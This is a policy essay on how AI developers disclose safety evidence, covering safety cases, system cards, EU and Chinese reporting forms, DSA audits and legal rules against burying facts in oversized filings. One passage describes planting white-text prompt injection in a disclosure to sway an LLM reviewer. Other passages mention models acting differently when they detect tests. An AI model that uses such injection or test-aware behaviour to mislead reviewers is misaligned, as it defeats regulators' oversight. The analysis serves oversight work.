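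Redaction limits what readers can check. When METR published its estimate of the research speed-up inside Anthropic, company co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR said, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers could follow METR's reasoning but had to trust METR on much of the evidence.

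### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

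The guidelines directly address Leveson's objection. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and present the findings in a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a flaw in the software that confines the model, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

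These rules give the argument practical consequences, which the Nimrod's argument never had. Still, the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI and share its interest in finishing the run. Auditors are to get enough access to verify the case, but according to 卜, the duty to publish covers investigations of serious incidents, not safety cases. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. Outsiders would need to see one, or an auditor's opinion of one, to know whether it meets the September standard.

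### Reconstructing the argument in the GPT-5 card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the argument from an ordinary system card, OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Two of them collected the card's claims, and a third settled disagreements. They then worked out what requirements the claims seemed intended to meet and drew diagrams linking evidence to conclusions.

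The analysis found 74 claims and 22 requirements. The requirement on chemical and biological weapons was supported by 29 claims, while those on fairness and on languages other than English each had a single piece of evidence. The evidence for fairness was one benchmark, and OpenAI had not defined "fairness". Eight requirements shared much of their evidence, so an error in one test could weaken several conclusions. A reader going chapter by chapter would probably miss this.

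The diagram for weapons also contains a mismatch. Khuu and colleagues phrased the requirement as GPT-5 having little or no chemical or biological capability, but half of the evidence concerned safeguards, which can keep people from using a dangerous ability but don't show that the model lacks it. The mistake may not be OpenAI's. The company treated the main GPT-5 reasoning model as highly capable in this area as a precaution, so it may never have meant to claim what the researchers inferred. Because OpenAI didn't state its requirements, three specialists had to guess them, and an official with less time would have to do the same.

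The study covers one card from August 2025, and other researchers might count the claims differently. Khuu and colleagues say their preliminary work on three other models suggests the same conclusion.

### Model M as a safety case

The developer of Model M could turn its filing into a short safety case using the facts already on its front page.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Public release of Model M poses an acceptable risk of misuse |
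| Side-claim | Ordinary users and expert attackers are the only groups that matter |
| Claim about ordinary users | The model refuses nearly all harmful prompts. Evidence: 3,920 refusals out of 4,000. |
| Claim about experts | Experts succeed in no more than 10% of attempts. Evidence: 12 of 50, so the claim is false. |
| Replacement claim | Account monitoring stops the experts who succeed. Evidence: none yet. |
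| Defeater | An attacker could open new accounts. Answer: none. |

The 98% refusal rate supports only the claim about ordinary users, so it can no longer lead the reviewer to overlook the experts' results. The reviewer can also see that the case for release now depends on monitoring that nobody has measured.

A less honest developer could replace the claim about the 10% limit with "our safeguards make expert attacks harder." The evidence would support the new claim, since 38 of the 50 attempts failed, and the case would look complete. In safety cases, as in summaries, developers should therefore have to state their claims in terms of the limits they set beforehand.

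The format also makes a conclusion easier to challenge than to approve. If a large case starts from one claim and splits each claim into three, four times over, it rests on 81 pieces of evidence. A reviewer would have to check all of them to approve the case, which would take about 34 hours of reading at five pages each and five minutes a page. Refuting it may require following only one branch to a piece of evidence that fails. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a full one should be "clear and checkable" but could easily be hundreds of pages long.

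A safety case should make it easier to find a decisive risk that contradicts a stated claim or leaves one without evidence. It helps much less with a risk that the developer never included, such as the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and in that situation a tidy argument may make a reviewer less suspicious. A reviewer with 20 hours should start with the claims that have no evidence and the side-claims about completeness. The best people to ask about completeness are often those who run the systems every day, such as the engineers who know which settings switch the filters off.

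## Standard forms, machine-readable records and software readers

A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses the claims in it. A standard form removes that choice, because a regulator or standards body sets the fields and every developer fills them in the same way. Suppose a form has four fields on expert attacks. The developer of Model M files it in March and again in June, after some repairs, and a competitor files it for Model N.

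| Field | Model M, March | Model M, June | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful expert attacks | 12 of 50 | 7 of 50 | |
| Developer's limit | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Version tested | Final | Final | |
| Time per expert | 2 days | 4 hours | |

The June filing looks like a pass on its own, with 14% of attacks succeeding against a limit of 15%. It looks much worse when compared with the March filing, because the developer raised the limit and gave the experts four hours instead of two days. The developer of Model N reported no expert test, which a reader could easily miss in a 300-page card, but the blank cells here are hard to overlook. If developers file such entries as machine-readable records (data in a fixed structure that software can sort and compare), a program can flag these problems for every model on the market.

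### The EU's two forms

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) offers signatories the optional Model Documentation Form as a simple way to put information required by the AI Act in one place. The form starts with a version number and a date, and its fields fall into eight groups.

| Group | What the developer enters | Recommended length |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Company, model name, proof of authenticity, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | None given |
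| Model properties | Architecture, design, types and maximum size of input and output, number of parameters | 120 words |
| Distribution and licenses | Where and how people can get the model, and on what terms | None given |
| Use | Intended or banned uses, suitable systems, required hardware and software | 800 words |
| Training process | Stages, methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | 600 words |
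| Data | Type, origin, size, selection, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | 1,400 words |
| Computing resources | Training time and number of operations | None given |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation used to run the model | 100 words |

The recommended answers total about 3,000 words, which an official could read in a quarter of an hour. Boxes beside each field show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products). Some readers get more precise information than others. For example, the AI Office gets the parameter count to two significant figures, while the others get one of eight ranges. The same method would suit sensitive test results. Model M's developer could tell the public that experts succeeded in "more than 10%" of attempts instead of blacking out the figure.

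The EU's form has four standard fields for energy but none for safety test results, which are the facts most likely to stop a release. The form covers duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and developers report systemic risks separately, in free prose.

The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents is closer to what a reviewer needs. The Commission published it on November 4, 2025, for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the template's stated purpose is consistent and transparent reporting.

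The law firm's article act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items. The first report must cover seven of them:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's part in it;
- what the developer has done or will do;
- what it recommends that officials do.

The other two are an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguard failures, and related patterns such as near misses. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

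A developer that does not yet know something must say so, so that an official can tell it did not overlook the question. But act legal remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests the template lacks one. If so, an official with several reports on the same incident would have to work out their order from other details. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents a separate draft form for high-risk systems, whose providers report to national authorities.

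The incident template applies only after something has gone wrong. Most of its fields would work equally well before a release to describe the worst failure found in testing.

### A verdict on every provision in China

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks companies that offer generative AI to the public to report whether they meet each requirement in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company assesses itself or hires an outside agency, and submits the report when it files its service with the authorities.

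The assessor must enter "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for every provision in four chapters, which cover training data, the model, safety measures, and the materials for filtering and testing. The assessor must support each "conforms" with evidence and give reasons for either of the other answers. If a company tried to meet a requirement and failed, it must describe what it did and how it plans to comply. If it chose a different measure, it must prove that the measure works as well as the required one. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house assessment.

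A company therefore can't leave a requirement unmentioned, as it could in a system card. But the report must also include an overall conclusion, which leaves out most of this information. The conclusion is "partially met" whether a company fails one mandatory provision or all but one.

The assessment gives a verdict only on the risks in those four chapters, and not on those in an earlier chapter, where the committee tells companies to pay close attention to AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or help create biological weapons. The 31 risks that companies must test for include eight violations of "socialist core values" but not biological weapons. Model M would probably do well, because one test requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and Model M refuses 98% of harmful prompts. No provision calls for experts to attack the model, so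 the 24% would not appear.

A national standard based on this document took effect on November 1, 2025, according to the translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard puts the assessment methods in an appendix for reference, so it is less clear how strictly companies must follow them. In its introduction to the translation (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), the Georgetown University research center CSET also doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

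### What reviewers found in the Digital Services Act reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish transparency reports and to hire independent auditors every year. The companies published the first transparency reports in November 2023 without a common template, which made the reports difficult to compare (Miller, 2023, *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare*). The Commission has since adopted templates for both transparency reports and audit reports.

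The first DSA audits covered 19 services and appeared at the end of 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by writers from KPMG, reports that 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions. Deloitte and KPMG were both among the auditors. When nearly every service fails, the overall opinion is as uninformative as China's "partially met", and the useful information is in the individual entries.

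Those entries made gaps easy to find. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. They included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel found nothing in the law that allows this, and argued that an auditor should look especially hard where a regulator suspects a violation.

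The auditors wrote very little in other fields. They had to state the criteria for judging compliance with each obligation, and for Facebook, EY copied the text of the law and added the company's own definitions where it had them. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling users, and campaigners had complained that on Facebook and Instagram this choice didn't last. EY did not raise the problem, probably because it had never worked out what the law required.

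Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three subjects, including advertising to minors, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had borrowed their techniques from financial auditing, which mostly checks that a control exists and works on the day of the visit. A recommendation system changes with every user, so the researchers want auditors to run simulated accounts and observe the results. They cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only compared TikTok's paperwork with its explanations would not find this error.

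The template did reveal some facts that companies had never volunteered. Auditors had to report the platforms' internal benchmarks, so outsiders learned that Facebook treats users as frequent offenders only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. An AI form that required reporting of each developer's limits would produce similar information.

A Commission official was less critical than these reviewers, telling MLex that the auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The reviewers mostly object to what the auditors chose not to examine, so both sides may be right. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did examine the duties under investigation and criticized the company's risk assessments. X then hired a different auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).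 No template can prevent a company from replacing a critical auditor, and AI developers in Illinois will also hire their own auditors.

### What Evaluation Cards measure

*Evaluation Cards* shows what software can do with records from many developers. The system takes data from benchmark descriptions, records of test runs, and model catalogs. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It links each result to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule, because a score "on MATH" could refer to several different tests.

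The software then checks whether somebody else could rerun the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree. It measures completeness by counting how many of 28 fields are filled in, with partial credit for incomplete entries.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% |
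| Combinations of model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% |
| Scores from several organizations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 |

The settings in the first row are basic, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. Reports can differ widely. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics test that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a reader who saw only one of these scores would not know that the others existed.

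The median completeness of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, is weak evidence about what the benchmarks' creators disclosed. The system gets most of its documentation from descriptions written by a language model, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects how many descriptions the software has produced so far.

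The project's researchers warn that a developer could present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when the score only shows that the fields are filled in. The system covers published results and leaves out decisions that developers never published, such as whether they fixed the protocol in advance. It also doesn't indicate whether a score is safe enough. Model M's 24% would appear without the 10% limit, so a regulator's version would need a field for the limit that developers must fill in.

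### Frontier models on a playing card

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the most useful facts about new AI models into something the size of a Pokémon card. The 22 model and system cards they collected totaled about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, ten times the length recommended for the EU's form.

Comparisons failed mainly because the developers had run different tests. Some cards had dozens of measured results and others a handful. Even when two companies named the same benchmark, they often used different subsets of tasks, different software around the model, or different limits on how long the model could reason. The best models all score near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so small differences mean little, but switching to a harder test prevents comparison with earlier models. OpenAI also called Astra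 its "most aligned model", a claim for which there was no common scale.

A form can make developers' results comparable only if it fixes the test conditions as well as the field names. Regulators could reasonably fix the conditions for a few tests and have every developer run them alongside its own. For all other tests, the form should record the conditions used, and readers should not rank the results.

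### Language models as readers

Language models can read a 3,000-page file in minutes, which could greatly reduce the problem of volume. Suppose a program finds the decisive page 95% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the other pages. The reviewer with 20 hours would spend about five of them on some 61 flagged pages and could read another 179 at random. The reviewer would then have just over a 95% chance of seeing the decisive page, compared with 8% without the program. If vague wording cut the program's success rate to 50%, the chance would still be 53%.

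These rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. In early tests of long-document reading, researchers hid an odd sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it, which is easier than noticing that a result matters. A more relevant finding, from Liu and Liu, is that a model can retrieve a risk without giving it any weight. The average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection has roughly 40,000 tokens, within the range Liu and Liu tested, but all 22 documents together would be about five times as long as the longest text in that experiment. A reviewer should therefore use the software to find passages but weigh them personally.

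Exceptions are the easiest thing for a summary to lose. The software that produces the benchmark descriptions in *Evaluation Cards* checks that the language model's text is accurate, but not that it includes everything important. A summary of Model M's file that reported the 98% and left out the 24% would pass such a check. Summaries can also become too general. "The model refused 98% of 4,000 prompts" might turn into "the model refuses harmful requests", which is no longer true. Kim and colleagues' good results with summaries of bloated disclosures are weak evidence against these risks, since they concerned only tone. Asking the software for exact quotations with page numbers, such as every result beyond one of the developer's limits, is safer than asking for an assessment of the file.

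A developer could also write its disclosure to influence the software that reads it. It could try prompt injection, for instance by telling the program in white text to describe the results favorably. OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of such attacks, but if a long file contained 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 47%. Hidden instructions would be proof of bad faith if anyone found them, but reassuring adjectives around each bad result are legal and might also work, as they did on the clinicians who read cancer abstracts. A developer with access to the reviewer's program could also run it on successive drafts until it no longer flagged page 214.

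The best software for reading a safety file may come from the company under review. AI graders are known to favor their own model family, which gives a regulator good reason not to rely on that software, although nobody has shown that a model would review its maker's safety file too leniently. Using a rival company's model would mean sending it confidential documents. A regulator could instead run a model with public weights on its own computers, which would protect secrets but somewhat reduce quality. It could then compare the results with those of a second model from another source.

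Government staff have begun to try such tools on public data. Three of the 12 people interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* work on evaluations at government agencies, and one of them said the system "is better than all of these other means". But the researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and did not measure whether the system helped anyone notice more problems. No regulator seems to have published error rates for software that reads AI safety files. Testing such software on files with planted failures would take less time than testing human reviewers, because a program can read hundreds of files overnight.

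### A field for what the form did not ask

Critics of standard forms say that they reward box-ticking. The Digital Services Act audits support this criticism, since EY could fill in the criteria for an obligation by copying the obligation's text. Forms also miss new risks. Nobody drafting one in 2025 would have thought to ask whether Anthropic's safety filters worked on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Solarova and colleagues, who criticize inconsistent audits, also warn that too much standardization would produce rules that can't adapt to new practices.

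Every form should therefore include an open field for anything else the developer knows that could change the decision. The incident template's item on near misses collects some of this information, but only after an incident. The developer should have to answer in no more than a page, put the most serious matter first, and have a senior person sign the answer, even if it is "nothing". A regulator could then punish a false "nothing" because it would be a specific statement.

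Many developers would still give bland answers in the open-ended fields. Regulators can make that harder by comparing all developers' answers. If three companies report that their models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and a fourth writes "nothing," the regulator should follow up with the fourth, and the next version of the form should have a field for this behavior.

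## Rules against flooding a reviewer with documents

A regulator can follow up a suspicious answer of "nothing" only if its staff have time left after reading the rest of the file, and the developer decides how long that file is. AI laws set almost no limits on its length. American regulators in other fields have had the same problem for decades, and some older areas of law have rules that AI regulators could copy.

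### Wagner's account of overwhelmed regulators

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that a company can gain control of a new regulation by sending the agency more information than it can process. She calls this information capture. It works even on officials who are determined to resist, unlike a bribe or the promise of a job, and it can happen when nobody intends it.

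An American agency that proposes a rule must consider every comment it receives. Comments can be any length, and the senders bear none of the burden of reading them. Courts also tend to reject an objection that a party did not first raise with the agency, so lawyers raise every objection they can think of. The agency expects lawsuits, so it tries to answer every objection. As the volume of documents grows, groups with little money drop out, and the agency loses the opponents who would have told it which of the industry's points were weak. Wagner blames "filter failure", meaning that the law does not make people select and digest information before they submit it. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* also argues that the courts' demands for reasons encourage companies to "bloat the process".

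Some of the excess is deliberate. Wagner quotes two professors, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, who wrote that a company's best tactic with a damaging document it cannot legally withhold is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

Courts protect themselves from excess paperwork better than agencies do, because they limit the length of briefs. Someone from a trade association described a dispute in which the Environmental Protection Agency's proposals and the association's comments filled about a foot and a half of bookshelf. When the dispute reached an appeals court, the association cut its case to 100 pages. It later conceded that on many of the other issues "we were just whining".

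Wagner reports that EPA staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week on comments from 481 commenters on one rule, the equivalent of 40 people working full time. Wagner, Barnes and Peters later studied the agency's standards for toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Before the EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups had 0.7. Industry supplied about 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups 4%. The EPA's changes after the comment period favored industry by four to one.

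The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* objects that the EPA had to base these standards on the best-performing 12% of plants, and so had to ask industry for data. The advocacy group says industry had 170 contacts per rule, 86 of them responses to compulsory requests, and assumes that the other 84 served the same purpose. The need for data would explain much of the imbalance in contacts, but not the imbalance in comments.

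These figures don't show that volume caused the outcome. Industry may have had better data, and Wagner acknowledged that the earlier counts of comments did not explain the imbalance they showed. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) notes that some scholars think public comment is largely window-dressing for a decision already made. The counts also don't show whether officials overlooked anything important.

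Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepted most of Wagner's diagnosis but thought agencies were less helpless than she suggested. Howard Learner, who runs an environmental law group, pointed out that trial judges routinely issue orders that narrow a dispute to its main issues, and that agencies could train their staff to do the same. He wrote "Oh, come on" in response to her idea that a small team of neutral officials should draft rules in isolation.

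The EPA sometimes has rival parties to point out weaknesses in a filing. An AI safety reviewer usually lacks this help because the developer is the only party filing anything. But the AI laws do not require the reviewer to answer every paragraph, which leaves more room to insist on a better file.

### Bans on misleading statements in AI law

California prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

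Bans matching California's start in New York and Illinois in 2027. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), all three states can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. For repeat violations, the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stays the same in California. Because the three laws are closely related, courts would probably interpret the bans similarly.

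The bans do not settle whether a true but buried statement can be misleading, so any answer is an interpretation. In Model M's original card, the experts' 24% success rate on page 214 is accurate, so it cannot be the offending statement. A state attorney general would have to argue that the 98% refusal rate on page 3 gives a false picture of the safeguards without the 24% beside it. This seems the better reading, because "misleading" would add little to "false" if it covered only untrue statements. The developer would reply that any reader could have found the 24% figure in the card.

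The clause that lets a system card serve as a transparency report would not exempt the developer from the ban. But the first part of the ban concerns only catastrophic risk, so if the experts had obtained help with credit card fraud, the state would probably have to rely on the second part and show that the card misled readers about whether the developer had complied with its framework.

The EU AI Act penalizes supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" under two articles. Article 99 covers replies to requests from national authorities and from the bodies that certify high-risk systems, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Under Article 101, the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they supplied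 such information intentionally or negligently. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The word "incomplete" is little help against flooding, since a flooded file contains everything. "Misleading" could cover a file arranged so that an official is likely to draw the wrong conclusion, but neither article mentions arrangement, so this too is interpretation. The clause in Article 101 also mentions formal requests for information, so a provider could argue that it covers only answers to those requests, not a Model Report sent under the Code of Practice.

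The AI Office can avoid most of this uncertainty by making a formal request under Article 91. The request must specify the information the Office wants and warn of the fine. Suppose the Office asks the developer of Model M to list every result that exceeded the developer's own limits. If the developer sends thousands of pages instead of a list, the Office would have a much stronger case that the answer was misleading, or even incomplete.

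### Buried facts and merger fines

American courts have held that a company can mislead shareholders by how it arranges true facts. Rule 14a-9, which governs proxy statements, prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading. The rule does not mention layout, but judges have addressed it through the buried facts doctrine. In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986), a federal appeals court explained that disclosure is inadequate if a company presents a fact in a way that obscures it. A company might hide the fact in a very long document, or scatter it in pieces that a reasonable shareholder would not connect.

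The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). It accepted that true statements elsewhere in a document can correct a misleading one, but not if only a reader with a financial analyst's skill would notice the conflict. A reviewer of AI safety documents is more expert than most shareholders, so a court that borrowed this test might expect the reviewer to notice more, though expertise would not help much with pages the reviewer had no time to read.

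A plaintiff who claims that a company buried facts may have to prove intent, depending on the rule the claim is brought under. Several appeals courts accept negligence for proxy statements. Under Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, the plaintiff must show that the company meant to deceive or was at least reckless. Honest companies spend money because of the doctrine, mainly on legal advice and lawsuits, since after any fall in the share price somebody can say that the bad news should have come earlier. A company can often defeat such a claim by printing the fact plainly under a sensible heading, however long the rest of the document is.

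A developer can also say nothing about a subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, although a half-truth does. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The state AI laws also prohibit misleading "statements", so a developer might face less risk under that ban if it left the subject out. The main obstacle would be its duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

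EU merger law is closer to the AI Act. Under Article 14 of the Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover if it intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information about a merger. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this at the time. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million.

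Facebook said its errors were not intentional, but the Commission could impose the fine for negligence. Honest companies therefore have to check their answers carefully, which they should do anyway. The fine did not affect the merger, which the Commission had cleared more than two and a half years earlier, and it was less than 1% of the announced price of $19 billion. A company that badly wants a deal or a launch can treat a fine of that size as a cost. The case only partly supports a rule against burying information, because Facebook gave the Commission a wrong answer rather than burying a correct one.

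### Rules on order, price and length

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other, and a company with something to hide may respond with far too many. Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the company either to produce documents "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or to organize and label them to match the categories in the request. A committee introduced this requirement in 1980 in response to reports that some parties deliberately mixed critical documents with others to obscure them. Even so, a judge can enforce the rule without deciding why the documents are in disorder.

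An honest company can follow the rule easily, because it can hand over its records as they are. But that option is also a loophole for a company whose records were always disorganized. Judges can reject disorganized records as an excuse, as one did in *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck* (1976), a case about a child burned in flammable pajamas. Sears said it could not easily find similar complaints because it filed them by the customer's name, and the judge ordered it to produce them anyway.

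The US patent office charges applicants who submit many references. Applicants must disclose earlier patents and publications that they know could defeat their claim to an invention. Courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately withheld one, so cautious lawyers list everything. Since January 19, 2025, the office has charged a total of $200 for more than 50 references, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200. The fee applies regardless of motive, so an honest applicant with a complicated invention pays as much as one who wants to hide an awkward reference among 300 others. Anyone with a valuable patent at stake can also afford $800.

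Federal agencies prepare environmental impact statements before approving large projects. Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act has limited these statements to 150 pages, or 300 for projects of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway in Utah with an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Like Wagner, the Court attributed part of the earlier growth in the statements' length to agencies' fear of strict judges.

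An agency can get around the length limit by moving text into an appendix, but it must still decide what belongs in the main text. The limit applies whatever the writer's intent. For an honest writer, the main drawbacks are the time spent editing and the risk of cutting something a reader needs. An AI developer under such a limit would have to choose whether to put the 24% figure in the main text, and an auditor could later ask who made that choice.

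Under its regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides within 60 days whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. It may refuse an application that is not in the required form, which includes a summary and a detailed index, or that "does not on its face contain" the required information. The full application fee has recently been more than $4 million, and a refused company loses a quarter of it, but the delay usually hurts the company more. The company can ask for a meeting and then insist that the agency review the application anyway.

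The FDA does not have to prove that anyone acted in bad faith, and it can act before spending months on a useless file. Honest companies have to prepare an index and a summary, which most large ones would do anyway. But "on its face" describes a fairly shallow check, so a company can pass it by including every required section and still make an important result hard to find.

### Two versions of a 6,000-page file

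Suppose the developer of Model M enlarges its 300-page card to 6,000 pages and sends it three days before the deadline for officials to object to the release. The 98% is still on page 3, but the 24% is now on page 4,280. An official who works eight hours a day and spends five minutes on each page can read 288 pages before the deadline, just under 5% of the file. Reading from the start, the official would need about 45 working days to reach the experts' results.

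In the padded version, the company's lawyers added 5,700 pages of genuine but irrelevant test logs. They supplied a summary and a full index, which lists the expert test as "Supplementary exercise 14b". One of the lawyers explained the purpose of the added pages in an internal message that the official has not seen. In the careless version, an engineer merged several teams' folders into one document, losing their order and duplicating many files. The document has no index, and nobody at the company noticed where the expert test had ended up.

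The table assumes that each rule applied to this filing, with the necessary changes. The entries on misleading information depend on the interpretations above.

| Tool | Padded version | Careless version | Could it help before the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on misleading statements | Probably caught, because of the 98% on page 3 | Caught if the claim was unreasonable | No |
| EU fines for misleading information | Probably caught | Probably caught, as negligence | No |
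| Buried facts doctrine | Caught | Caught under the proxy rules, but not easily under the antifraud rule | Rarely |
| Duty to organize documents | Caught only if someone notices the false label | Caught | Yes, if an official can order a new version quickly |
| Fee for volume | Charged, but not stopped | Charged, but not stopped | Hardly |
| Page limit without appendices | Padding moves to an appendix | The developer must choose what goes in the main text | Partly |
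| Refusal to file | Not caught | Caught | Yes |

Under the rules that work quickly, the careless developer does worse than one that floods reviewers on purpose, because those rules check the form of a file and the deliberate flooder has the resources to get the form right. The rules that could punish the padding take effect after the model is in use, possibly years later. In California, the lawyer's message would destroy the good-faith defense, but officials would see it only if something made them suspicious enough to investigate.

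Since the official misses the same 24% in both cases, a regulator should be able to demand a better file without proving intent.

### A signed statement, a review clock and a right to return

A signed statement would avoid the difficult question of whether a true figure can mislead. A senior person at the developer would sign this sentence: "Every result beyond our own limits, and every other risk we know of that could change this decision, is in the summary." If Model M's summary contained only the 98%, the sentence would be false in both versions. The careless developer might also discover its mistake in time, because the signer would have good reason to ask each test team for its worst result.

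Honest executives will worry about vouching for things they don't know. Rules usually let them sign to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, but that gives a dishonest executive a reason to inquire as little as possible. A regulator could set a minimum inquiry, such as getting a written answer from the head of every test team. A frightened signer might also list 200 trivial risks in the summary, making the serious ones hard to find. Limiting the summary to two pages, with results beyond the developer's limits listed first, would prevent most of this.

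Wagner (2020) goes further in *Incomprehensibility and the Law*, arguing that companies can comply fully with disclosure rules and avoid fraud charges while still overwhelming their readers. She thinks requirements such as plain English do little because companies still have a motive to confuse. She wants the law to make speakers show that their intended audience can reasonably understand the key message, and bear the consequences if they can't. Under that rule, Model M's developer would have to show that a competent official could find the 24% figure in three days, and it could not do so with either version.

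The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar doubts that this can work. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Comprehensibility* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), he argues that disclosures fail because the decisions they inform are complicated, and that a shorter text may leave out something the reader needs. Wagner replied in the same publication, in *Moving Toward Comprehensibility in the Legal System*, that she was not asking for less information and that a message may need plenty of detail to be clear. Ben-Shahar's examples mostly involve ordinary people choosing loans or medical treatment. His objection is weaker when a trained reviewer only has to notice one number beyond a limit, and stronger when a risk depends on several uncertain tests, because no layout will make that judgment easy.

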